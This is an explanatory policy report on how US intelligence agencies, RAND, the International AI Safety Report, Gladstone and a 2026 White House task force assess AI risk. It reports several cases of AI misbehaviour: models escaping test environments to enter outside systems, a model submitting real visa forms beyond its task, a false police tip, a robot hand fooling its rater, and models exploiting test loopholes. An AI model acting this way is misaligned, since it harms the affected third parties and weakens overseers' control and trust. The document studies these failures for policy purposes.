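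The sections on cyber attack and weapons of mass destruction do not mention AI, though Anthropic had reported an AI-run espionage campaign four months earlier. The assessment used information available up to 14 March. Within weeks, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, so the assessment would soon have been out of date even if it had covered AI well.

Tulsi Gabbard, then the DNI, said in her statement to the Senate intelligence committee on 18 March that AI "will likely accelerate the threats in the cyber domain" (ODNI, 2026), a forecast missing from the written assessment. Her example was an operation in August 2025 in which attackers used an AI tool to extort money from governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One reported that China ran the operation, but Gabbard did not name a country in her prepared text. She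 also spoke of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". That comes closer to a warning about loss of control than anything in the written assessment, but "may" does not indicate how likely this is.

### Whether AI only magnifies older threats

Observers have interpreted these statements very differently. Klippenstein (2026), in *Is the AI Apocalypse for Real?*, contrasted the agencies' calm with the talk of human extinction in the press. He understands the intelligence community's view to be that "AI simply magnifies threats that are already there", and he thinks it is basically right. The Cipher Brief concluded from the 2026 assessment that the agencies now treat AI as a central source of power and strategic risk. The National Interest (2026) approved of the technology chapter but complained that the agencies had hedged on more pressing matters,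 such as cyber operations already under way.

The assessment offers some support for Klippenstein's view. Almost every danger in the AI section is an old one, such as war, cyber attack or competition with a rival power. Gabbard's forecast about cyber threats also fits his view. Klippenstein concedes that the agencies are prone to exaggerating threats, which makes their restraint about AI more significant.

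Both the document and Gabbard raised the danger of a machine acting against the wishes of the people in charge of it. That is a new kind of danger, so the full text does not show that the agencies think AI only magnifies existing threats. The document also does little to show AI magnifying those threats. Its silence about catastrophe does not mean that the agencies dismissed the possibility. The cyber section is silent about AI too, yet Gabbard told the Senate on the day her office released the document that AI hacking was a threat.

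The assessment's scope is another reason for caution. It covers the most direct and serious threats, "primarily during the next year", so the drafters could have left out a danger they expected in five years. But they did not apply this limit strictly, since they forecast that the number of missiles able to reach the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. They could have made a ten-year forecast about AI too, but did not. Perhaps the agencies had no agreed view, or had one and kept it classified.

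Politics also affects what goes into the assessment. Gabbard told senators that it followed the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy, so the space a subject receives reflects how much it matters to the administration as well as how much it worries analysts.

An NIE would settle more of this argument than an annual list of threats, because its drafters would have to answer a set question that an annual list can omit. If that question were how likely people are to lose control of an AI system within ten years, the drafters would have to give a probability and a confidence level, and any agency that disagreed could record a dissent.

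### The bill for an estimate on Chinese AI

Two members of the House have proposed an estimate on part of the subject. Eugene Vindman, a Democrat, and August Pfluger, a Republican, introduced H.R. 6909, the U.S. House of Representatives' *China AI Threat Assessment Act* (2025), on 18 December 2025. It would give the DNI 180 days to send Congress an NIE on AI systems that organisations in China develop or deploy. The estimate would have to contain five elements:

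1. an evaluation of whether Chinese commercial AI systems have built-in bias, including targeting by ethnicity, religion, political views or nationality;
2. an analysis of their training data, design and intended uses;
3. an assessment of how China could use them for influence campaigns, surveillance or the manipulation of information against the United States and its allies;
4. the risks that their worldwide spread poses to democratic norms, civil liberties and military decisions;
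5. recommendations on how the intelligence community and American allies should monitor, assess and counter harmful uses of Chinese AI.

The six-month deadline is reasonable. It is far longer than the three weeks allowed for the Iraq estimate, and about a third of the time that the 2007 Iran estimate took. The DNI would have to coordinate the work with the heads of the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, among others.

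The fifth element would break the custom that estimates do not recommend policy. The custom is meant to prevent advice on how to counter Chinese systems, such as by banning Chinese models. Advice on how to monitor those systems would do little harm, because it concerns the agencies' own work.

A larger problem is that the estimate would cover little of the danger from AI. None of the five elements mentions loss of control, biological weapons or cyber attack. The estimate would not cover an American model that helped a Russian gang hack a hospital, or one that escaped its developer. But the bill defines AI so broadly that it includes any software that performs a task requiring human-like perception or decisions. Drafters would have to cover any such system with a link to China, from facial recognition to chatbots.

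It is also odd to use secret intelligence for the first two elements, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models and outside researchers can test them for bias directly. The agencies could contribute more on the third element by finding out what the Chinese government plans to do with the models.

The House referred the bill to its intelligence committee the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

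The defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee must study the path towards much more capable systems and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. The act did not order an NIE on AI, and the committee's report will not be an independent judgement by the whole intelligence community, because the committee belongs to one department and will also advise it on how to adopt AI.

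### The House committee's "failure of imagination"

The House Intelligence Committee, which received H.R. 6909, published its own warning about AI on 31 August 2026 in its *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026). The review marks 25 years since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the committee's leaders from both parties signed it. The original commission blamed the attacks partly on a "failure of imagination", because officials had not taken seriously a threat that did not fit their categories.

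A witness, Johns Hopkins University professor Benjamin Buchanan, applied that phrase to AI. He told the committee that AI presented "in its own way, a similar kind of challenge". He said the technology was advancing faster than government institutions were adapting, and that the most important data were in private companies. The committee quoted him with approval, but used the phrase itself only in its conclusion, about al-Qaeda's use of airliners as weapons. It then warned that the country must not lose its capacity to imagine the worst. Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, made a similar appeal when the review came out, saying the next strategic attack "may not involve hijacked airplanes" (IANS, 2026).

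The eleventh of the committee's 20 recommendations is headed "Address 'Black Swan' Risks Posed by AI Advancement". A black swan is a rare event that people do not foresee. The committee warns that AI could make it much easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon or another weapon of mass destruction, a danger that experts have discussed for years. It wrote that advanced models "amplify existing risks", which supports Klippenstein's view more directly than anything in the agencies' assessment. The recommendation does not mention loss of control.

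The committee also covered the subject the agencies had dropped. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who helped lead the review, had said at a hearing that one adversary could now generate fake voices and videos and millions of fake messages. Citing public reports, the committee added that China and Russia may be stirring up arguments among Americans over new AI data centres.

The committee's remedies are much vaguer than the warning. It found "no single approach" to the danger and asked the agencies and policymakers to "carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from terrorists. It also wanted the agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, with testing and human oversight. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee’s Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* mocked the committee for proposing no specific measure that could prevent an AI disaster.

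That criticism of the eleventh recommendation is fair, but some of the others would help a little, such as sharing more threat information with private companies and studying why analysts were right as well as why they were wrong. The committee's review also repeated more useful advice from the 9/11 Commission, which had wanted the government to make imagination routine by using red teams and listing warning signs for each kind of attack. But the committee did not ask anyone to make such a list for AI, and it did not recommend an NIE on the subject.

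### What officials think in private

Two days later, *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gave some idea of what an estimate might have to cover. It reports a survey that put more than 70 questions to 111 people who work on national security. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran the survey, and two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute. About 87 per cent of respondents were serving or had served in the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience. Nearly half had worked for the Defense Department, according to *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

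The survey's respondents gave a median probability of 33 per cent that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, and 87 per cent of them put it at 10 per cent or higher. If everyone answered that question, the group that put it at 10 per cent or higher must have included at least 80 current or former officials, because only about 14 respondents had never worked for the government.

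The respondents disagreed widely. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, and many people were close to one extreme or the other. Some of the disagreement probably comes from different readings of the question. One person might count an AI agent that breaks out of a test for an afternoon, and another only a system that nobody can ever shut down.

The answers about catastrophe suggest that most respondents had something milder than disaster in mind when they considered AI operating outside human control. Only one in four put the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050 at 10 per cent or more. If the same people answered both questions, more than 60 per cent of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years, but a less than 10 per cent chance of a global catastrophe by 2050.

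Respondents also said how much risk of catastrophe they would accept. The idea came from Arthur Compton, a physicist who in 1942 had to consider the odds that an atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent put the actual risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. That figure could include people who thought the risk was low, such as someone who estimated it at 1 per cent but would accept only 0.5 per cent.

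When they ranked the main threats from advanced AI, respondents mostly chose familiar ones:

| Threat | Share who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Misuse by adversaries | 72% |
| Automated disinformation | 51% |
| Security flaws in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually giving up decisions to AI | 39% |

The agencies' 2026 assessment no longer included the second item. The ranking also partly supports Klippenstein, because adversaries who misuse AI are using a new tool to carry out an old threat. But people who thought AI only magnified existing threats probably wouldn't have put the chance of it operating outside human control at one in three.

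The survey has several weaknesses as evidence. The respondents were not a random sample of officials, and more than 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer 70 questions about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on advanced AI, supported and partnered in the project. The respondents gave personal opinions, and nobody checked these against classified evidence or asked agencies to agree on them.

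The institute collected the survey answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had happened during a test of OpenAI's own technology. It was one of several cases that summer in which frontier models got past the limits set on them and acted against real systems. Publicity about those cases cannot have raised the survey's numbers, and the same people might give higher ones today.

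The results would be awkward to express in the language of an estimate. The median answer, a 33 per cent chance, is "unlikely" on the official American scale. Drafters who used it could write that AI is unlikely to operate outside human control within ten years, and many readers would find that reassuring. The sentence would also leave out the quarter of respondents who put the chance at 75 per cent or more, which is at least "likely" on the same scale.

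## AI risk assessments made outside the intelligence agencies

In 2022 Congress ordered an assessment of the worst dangers facing humanity, which RAND wrote. Congress did not include the DNI among the officials to consult. Governments have also obtained assessments of AI risk from an international panel of scientists and from a small company working for the State Department. The authors published their work, and many of them knew AI well, but they did not have the intelligence agencies' secret sources, and their work was not guaranteed readers as a National Intelligence Estimate is.

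### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022

The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), which Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced in June 2022, would have given the intelligence agencies a large role. The president would have set up a committee that included the DNI and the head of the NIC. The assessment would have reviewed how well intelligence collection and early warning worked for each danger, and could have had a classified annex.

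Congress passed a revised version that December as part of the yearly defence authorization act, and dropped all of this from the sections on the assessment. It gave the job to the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The U.S. Code lists 16 groups of officials for them to work with, from the national security adviser to the head of NASA. Several of the departments listed, such as State and Energy, have intelligence branches of their own, so the intelligence agencies could still contribute indirectly.

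The law defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction. Congress asked for three kinds of forecast:

- experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences;
- similar estimates for each of the most worrying dangers, "where reasonably feasible and credible";
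- a judgement on whether the risk would rise or fall significantly over ten years, and why.

The first report was due in December 2023 and the next is due ten years later. Ten years is a reasonable interval for assessing the risk from supervolcanoes, but it is far too long for AI. Britain's NCSC had to replace its first assessment of AI and cyber attack after 15 months.

### RAND's report of 2024

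The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA passed the work to a research centre that RAND runs for the department. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, searched research databases for unclassified work on six hazards and summarised what they found. The report came out around the end of October 2024, ten months late, going by the date in Pielke (2024), *Global Existential Risks*.

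| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Asteroids and comets | One about 3 km wide every 10 million years or so | Craters and telescope observations |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Climate change | Below 1% for warming of more than 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades |
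| Pandemics | No figure, though human behaviour is making them likelier | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered diseases |
| Supervolcanoes | One eruption every 15,000 years or so | Good on past eruptions, limited on timing and global effects |

Geologists can count old eruptions, so the authors could put the yearly chance of a supervolcano at 0.0067 per cent, or about 0.2 per cent over 30 years, but AI has no such record. The authors doubted that asking experts for their best guesses would help much with a danger so new and poorly understood. They also thought that comparing six very different hazards by probability would be more misleading than informative. Instead, they described how each danger could unfold, so that officials could see where to intervene. Their list of tasks leaves out the estimate of total risk over 30 years that the law required.

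Intelligence analysts in the same position would give odds and say they had low confidence in them. RAND warned in a footnote against confusing the two: "Low confidence is not a proxy for low probability."

Their chapter on AI still blurs it. They called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, but also wrote that there was "no compelling evidence" that AI could take power from people within 30 years, and that such scenarios remained thought exercises. Most officials would take this to mean that the danger is small. If the authors believed that, a rough probability would have been clearer, and if they did not, the passage is misleading. They did cite other people's estimates, including a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly for humanity in the long run.

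The assessment is also inconsistent about the trend. One of its tables lists the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, but according to the accompanying text, uncertainties make the change hard to judge with any confidence.

### AI as a danger that worsens others

The main finding on AI is that it amplifies existing dangers. Unlike an asteroid or a virus, which can kill people directly, AI has to act through something else, such as a weapon, a pathogen or a power grid.

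Willis and colleagues described two ways this could happen. In the first, people who want to cause a catastrophe use AI to get information or find weaknesses. In the second, a system with influence over something important pursues a goal that differs from what its owners want. Willis and colleagues illustrated the second with a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball, using a human observer who rewarded success. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to have grabbed it, and the observer rewarded that too.

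The authors thought the least likely path to nuclear war was an AI system causing a launch that no human intended. They thought it much more likely that a system for interpreting warning data would wrongly report an attack and a leader would retaliate. A government might also strike first because it overestimated AI's ability to find all of its enemy's missiles. On disease, they worried about models that can design dangerous molecules, but noted that an attacker would still have to make the molecules.

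The method favoured this finding because researchers have studied wars and epidemics for decades, so a review of published work will turn up much more evidence that AI could worsen a known danger than that it could create a new one. The incidents of summer 2026, when frontier models escaped their limits, have since added to the evidence on control. The question is no longer only philosophical, although none of the incidents came close to a takeover.

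### What the government did with it

The act also told the department and FEMA to add an annex to each of the federal government's joint disaster plans, with a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe. The strategy had to cover basic needs, cooperation with states and charities, public alerts, and help from allies. A national exercise would then test it. The clause ordering the annexes sets no deadline, and it is unclear whether officials have written them.

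RAND's report would have been little help with AI. It marked response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because AI could cause a catastrophe in too many undefined ways. This is hard to reconcile with the report's main finding that AI mostly makes epidemics, wars and blackouts worse, since the plans for those threats would then apply to AI too.

### Could AI kill everyone?

In May 2025 RAND published a narrower study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed and led it, described the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would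 try.

| Scenario | How it would work | What stands in the way | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | AI brings about the launch of all 12,000 or more warheads | People are too numerous and too widely spread | No plausible route to extinction |
| Engineered disease | AI designs and spreads several lethal pathogens | Isolated communities would survive and need hunting down | Not possible to rule out |
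| Deliberate heating | AI secretly has factories make a few hundred million tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases | It would have to hide an enormous industrial effort | A real extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear |

Extinction is a very high threshold. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8 billion, a disease would have to kill all but about one in every 1.6 million people.

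The team concluded that to succeed in any of the scenarios, an AI system would have to aim to cause extinction, control key physical systems, be able to persuade or deceive people, and be able to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer thought it plausible that someone could build such a system, perhaps by accident. But he opposed halting AI development, because people value its benefits. He preferred measures that would help regardless of the source of the danger, such as fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases, better monitoring for epidemics and research on AI safety.

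Like the Rumsfeld Commission, the team asked what could happen, and its answer has similar uses and limits. Analysts can watch for the four requirements and for any unexplained production of the gases. But the study doesn't estimate how likely extinction is, and readers supplied their own estimates. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) said AI was "currently unlikely" to wipe out humanity on its own. The team had concluded instead that extinction was not plausible unless someone intended it and overcame major obstacles.

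Extinction is also too high a threshold for a government, since RAND's test would not count a nuclear war that left a few million survivors. Some readers also objected that the study underrates the danger after a loss of control, when an AI system that already had power over people would not need to hide its plans or hurry, and could order some people to kill others. The team partly anticipated this kind of objection, since it accepted that a determined attacker might combine several methods and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

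### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in November 2023 wanted a shared scientific account of what advanced AI can do and what dangers it brings. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the resulting series, the International AI Safety Report. The first edition appeared in January 2025. Bengio's team issued two short updates that autumn and released the second edition on 3 February 2026, in time for a summit in India, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

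More than 100 experts contributed to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A team of over 30 wrote the text, and Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the project. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a full draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD had each nominated a member of the panel. The writers had full discretion over the text, whereas governments approve the IPCC's climate summaries line by line. Like the drafters of an NIE, they made no policy recommendations.

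The International AI Safety Report describes disagreements among experts but does not attach names to positions or record formal dissents. On jobs, for example, it says that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. A disclaimer adds that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any contributor, including the chair. Readers therefore cannot tell which passages a particular contributor would reject, although the contributors' views differ widely. The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects it to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did.

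The assessment found growing evidence of misuse. Criminals and groups linked to governments were already using AI in cyber attacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 per cent of the flaws in real software. The assessment was inconclusive on whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It was still unclear how much the practical difficulty of making such weapons would hold novices back.

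Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This definition excludes a system that escapes only briefly, which some of the national security officials surveyed in 2026 may have counted. Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control as they define it, but were getting better at relevant ones, such as working without supervision. Models had also become more likely to recognise tests and to exploit loopholes in them, so developers might miss a dangerous ability before release.

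The summary of the evidence does not give its own probability of loss of control. For the future of AI in general, the OECD supplied four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stagnation to faster progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped forecast what AI would be able to do.

The 2026 edition went out of date quickly. It used evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The judgement that current systems could not cause a loss of control may still be right, but it was about models that developers have since replaced.

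The United States signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, but at the Paris summit in February 2025 it declined to sign the joint statement, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Twenty-nine countries, including China, have a nominee on the 2026 panel, but the United States does not. Americans still had a large part in the work. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology contributed, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers.

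### The Gladstone report

The State Department had paid for a much more alarming assessment before either of these came out. In November 2022 it gave a $250,000 contract to Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI. Three people wrote the resulting report, *Defense in Depth*, which came out in March 2024. They had spent more than a year speaking to over 200 people, including officials, outside experts and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

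The assessment warned of weaponisation, in which people use AI for cyber, biological or other attacks, and of loss of control over AI. It compared the possible effect on global security to the arrival of nuclear weapons, and said that in the worst case AI could threaten human survival.

In interviews, company employees described worries about safety and security that their employers had not made public, which RAND's search of published research could not have found. But many of them spoke anonymously, so readers could not judge how much they knew or how typical they were. Some AI researchers privately put the chance of global and irreversible harm from AI during 2024 at between 4 and 20 per cent. The interviewers cautioned that these figures were informal and probably biased. The year passed without such a disaster, which is slight evidence against the 20 per cent figure and almost none against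 the 4 per cent figure.

The report's recommendations attracted more attention than its evidence. It recommended that Congress create an AI agency and ban training models with more than a set amount of computing power. It suggested a limit just above what developers had used for the leading models at the time. It also recommended tighter controls on chips, and said the government should consider making it a crime to publish the inner workings of powerful models.

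The report carried a notice that it did not represent the government's views. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the ban on training, and neither the ban nor the proposed agency became law. In January 2025 President Trump revoked even President Biden's milder order, which had required developers to report their largest training projects. Developers have since gone far beyond the proposed limit without causing a catastrophe. That suggests the limit was too low, but it does not show that the two dangers were imaginary.

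An NIE customarily assesses a threat without recommending what to do about it. Gladstone AI's report also proposed a drastic programme, which gave anyone who disliked the programme a reason to dismiss the report's judgement of the danger.

### An expert panel or an intelligence estimate

Outsiders can check a published assessment. Any reader can see that the table and text in RAND's assessment disagree about the trend in AI risk, and can tell RAND. The drafters of the 2002 estimate on Iraq had no outside readers to check their claims about the aluminium tubes.

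Expert panels also know more about advanced AI models. Many contributors to the international report study or test these models for a living, and few of the intelligence agencies are likely to have comparable skill. A panel can also examine American companies as closely as Chinese ones, but an NIE could not. Because China has a nominee on the international panel, Chinese officials have less reason to dismiss its findings as American propaganda.

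No outside panel can find out what a government is hiding. RAND used published research, the international report relied mostly on the same kind of material, and Gladstone AI interviewed people who chose to talk. None of these sources could show whether China's army had given an AI model control of weapons, or whether a foreign intelligence service had stolen an American model. The intelligence agencies have a large advantage, but only in learning foreign secrets. Much of the missing evidence about AI is inside American companies, and the agencies have no general right to inspect it.

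An estimate is also more likely to reach the president and the intelligence committees. The 2022 act directed its assessment to four other committees of Congress, and the State Department was free to ignore the report it had paid for. But officials who receive a warning may still do nothing, as the agencies' warnings about a pandemic showed.

The strongest argument for using the intelligence agencies is how they handle dissent. Where the international report describes a disagreement among experts, an official cannot tell whether they are evenly split or only two in a hundred object. An NIE names the agency that disagrees. One included the State Department's dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme, which a text written by consensus would probably have left out.

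Outside experts are therefore better placed to judge what AI systems can do and how people might lose control of them, while the agencies are better placed to judge what rival governments are doing with AI. Only the agencies have rules that would require them to give odds for any forecast they made. RAND largely avoided giving odds on AI, and no agency has published odds for loss of control.

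## The Super Intelligence Force of 2026

RAND, the international panel and Gladstone AI had no guarantee that officials would read their work, let alone act on it. In October 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports directly to him, and made the Director of National Intelligence its chair. The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. This is the closest the United States has publicly come to a government-wide assessment of AI risk under its intelligence chief, but the report will not be an NIE.

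The name comes from an executive order of 29 September, in which Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Researchers usually use that term for systems far more capable than people. Unless the task force defines the term early, readers could mistake a judgement about today's chatbots for one about machines nobody has built.

### The September accord

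On the day of that order, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

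1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, including in cyber security, biology and chemistry;
2. an internal team that checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the other three and receives their reports.

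Companies should also make sure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed such failures. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta reported tests in which models also got beyond their limits.

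The accord creates no legal duties, although the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

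The government still needs to find out how much danger remains if Amodei is right, or mainly to check that the companies keep their promises if Sacks is. The accord helps little with either task, because the auditors report to company boards and not to the government. Boards and executives may also ignore what they hear. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

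### The task force and its deadline

Trump announced the task force on Sunday 4 October. Its chair, Jay Clayton, is a lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and became DNI in the summer of 2026. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said they would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

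They also have to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions", according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter there. Its report is due within 120 days, but the deadline depends on when that period began. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), an AFP story based on The Wall Street Journal's reporting, gave the 120-day limit before the charter existed. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts from the adoption of the charter, which puts the deadline at 12 February. As of early December 2026, the report does not appear to have been published.

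Both dates fall a few weeks before the agencies usually present their Annual Threat Assessment to Congress in March, so Clayton will put his name to two accounts of AI in quick succession. If the task force treats a danger as serious and the threat assessment leaves it out, senators can ask him why.

### What the task force has to produce

The task force is to describe AI's risks and opportunities, recommend what role the federal government should play, and prepare plans for threats that AI makes possible. It is also meant to prevent overregulation, according to the Journal.

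That last instruction settles part of the answer in advance. A drafter who found a large danger that only new rules would reduce would be arguing against the task force's purpose. The drafter could still report the danger honestly, but would have a reason to describe it in milder terms. Bloomberg, citing a White House account, reported that participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting.

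The task force also agreed to commission a separate report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, in three areas:

- cyber security and critical infrastructure;
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses;
- "model control and accountability".

The third area matters most for assessing loss of control. In March the intelligence agencies wrote two sentences of advice about human control of machines and did not estimate the danger. Scientists who have to write a whole section on the subject will find it harder to avoid saying which systems might escape control, and how.

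The three areas omit some important subjects, including disinformation and the military plans of rival governments. More than half of the security specialists surveyed earlier in 2026 ranked automated disinformation among their top three threats. The task force could cover both subjects in its own report. It may have to finish that report without the scientists' work if they need more time than is left.

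### Incidents in the laboratories

The task force acted on its first case before its first meeting. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It made 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

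Anthropic notified the department on 8 October. The next day the task force stated that AI companies have a national security obligation to disclose and remedy incidents involving their models. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that the statement named no penalties for companies that fail to comply. At the meeting on 15 October, the task force put Michael in charge of building a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems.

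On 16 October the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. The guidance sets out detailed practices, but following them is voluntary. Companies now also have a reporting duty, which has no known penalties.

The guidance usefully defines a "control incident". Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that one occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises the limits its operator set. An event counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an attacker directed the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The term separates incidents caused by the AI system from ordinary cyber incidents, in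 which a computer system is the target.

The visa applications look like a control incident by this definition. They fall far short of the international panel's definition of loss of control, which requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. If an assessment used the two terms loosely, readers could mistake 20 unwanted forms for the start of a catastrophe or dismiss a real warning as a clerical error.

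The guidance also covers near-misses (events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident without becoming one) and sets up channels for companies to report them. Companies should keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, find the underlying cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Hoefer argues that collecting such reports would show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them.

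This would be better evidence than the drafters of earlier assessments had, but counts of incidents are easy to misread. Suppose companies report 20 incidents in a quarter when their agents carry out 10 million tasks, and 40 in the next quarter, when the agents carry out 40 million. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen from two per million tasks to one. A count can also rise because companies search harder for incidents. The task force will need to know how many tasks the agents performed and how closely anyone watched them.

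Incidents also come to light slowly. In July one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay. If other incidents take as long to surface, a report due in February could miss most of what happened after November.

The other difficulty is that companies may not be candid. A frank report shows what a company's engineers knew and when they knew it, and Hoefer points out that this could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. The task force's membership makes the problem worse, because Ferguson's commission can take companies to court for deceiving consumers. Companies might tell the task force more if it promised not to pass their reports to his staff, but the public would then have to trust the task force to deal with misconduct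 in some other way.

### The government's own tests

The task force can also draw on tests that the government runs itself. Trump ordered these on 2 June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Breaking Defense (2026) called the agency's role in the order central.

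Developers of covered models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order also rules out using this scheme as the basis for a compulsory licence.

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Three days later officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House and settled on a voluntary framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the government did not publish the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how demanding the tests are or how high the threshold is.

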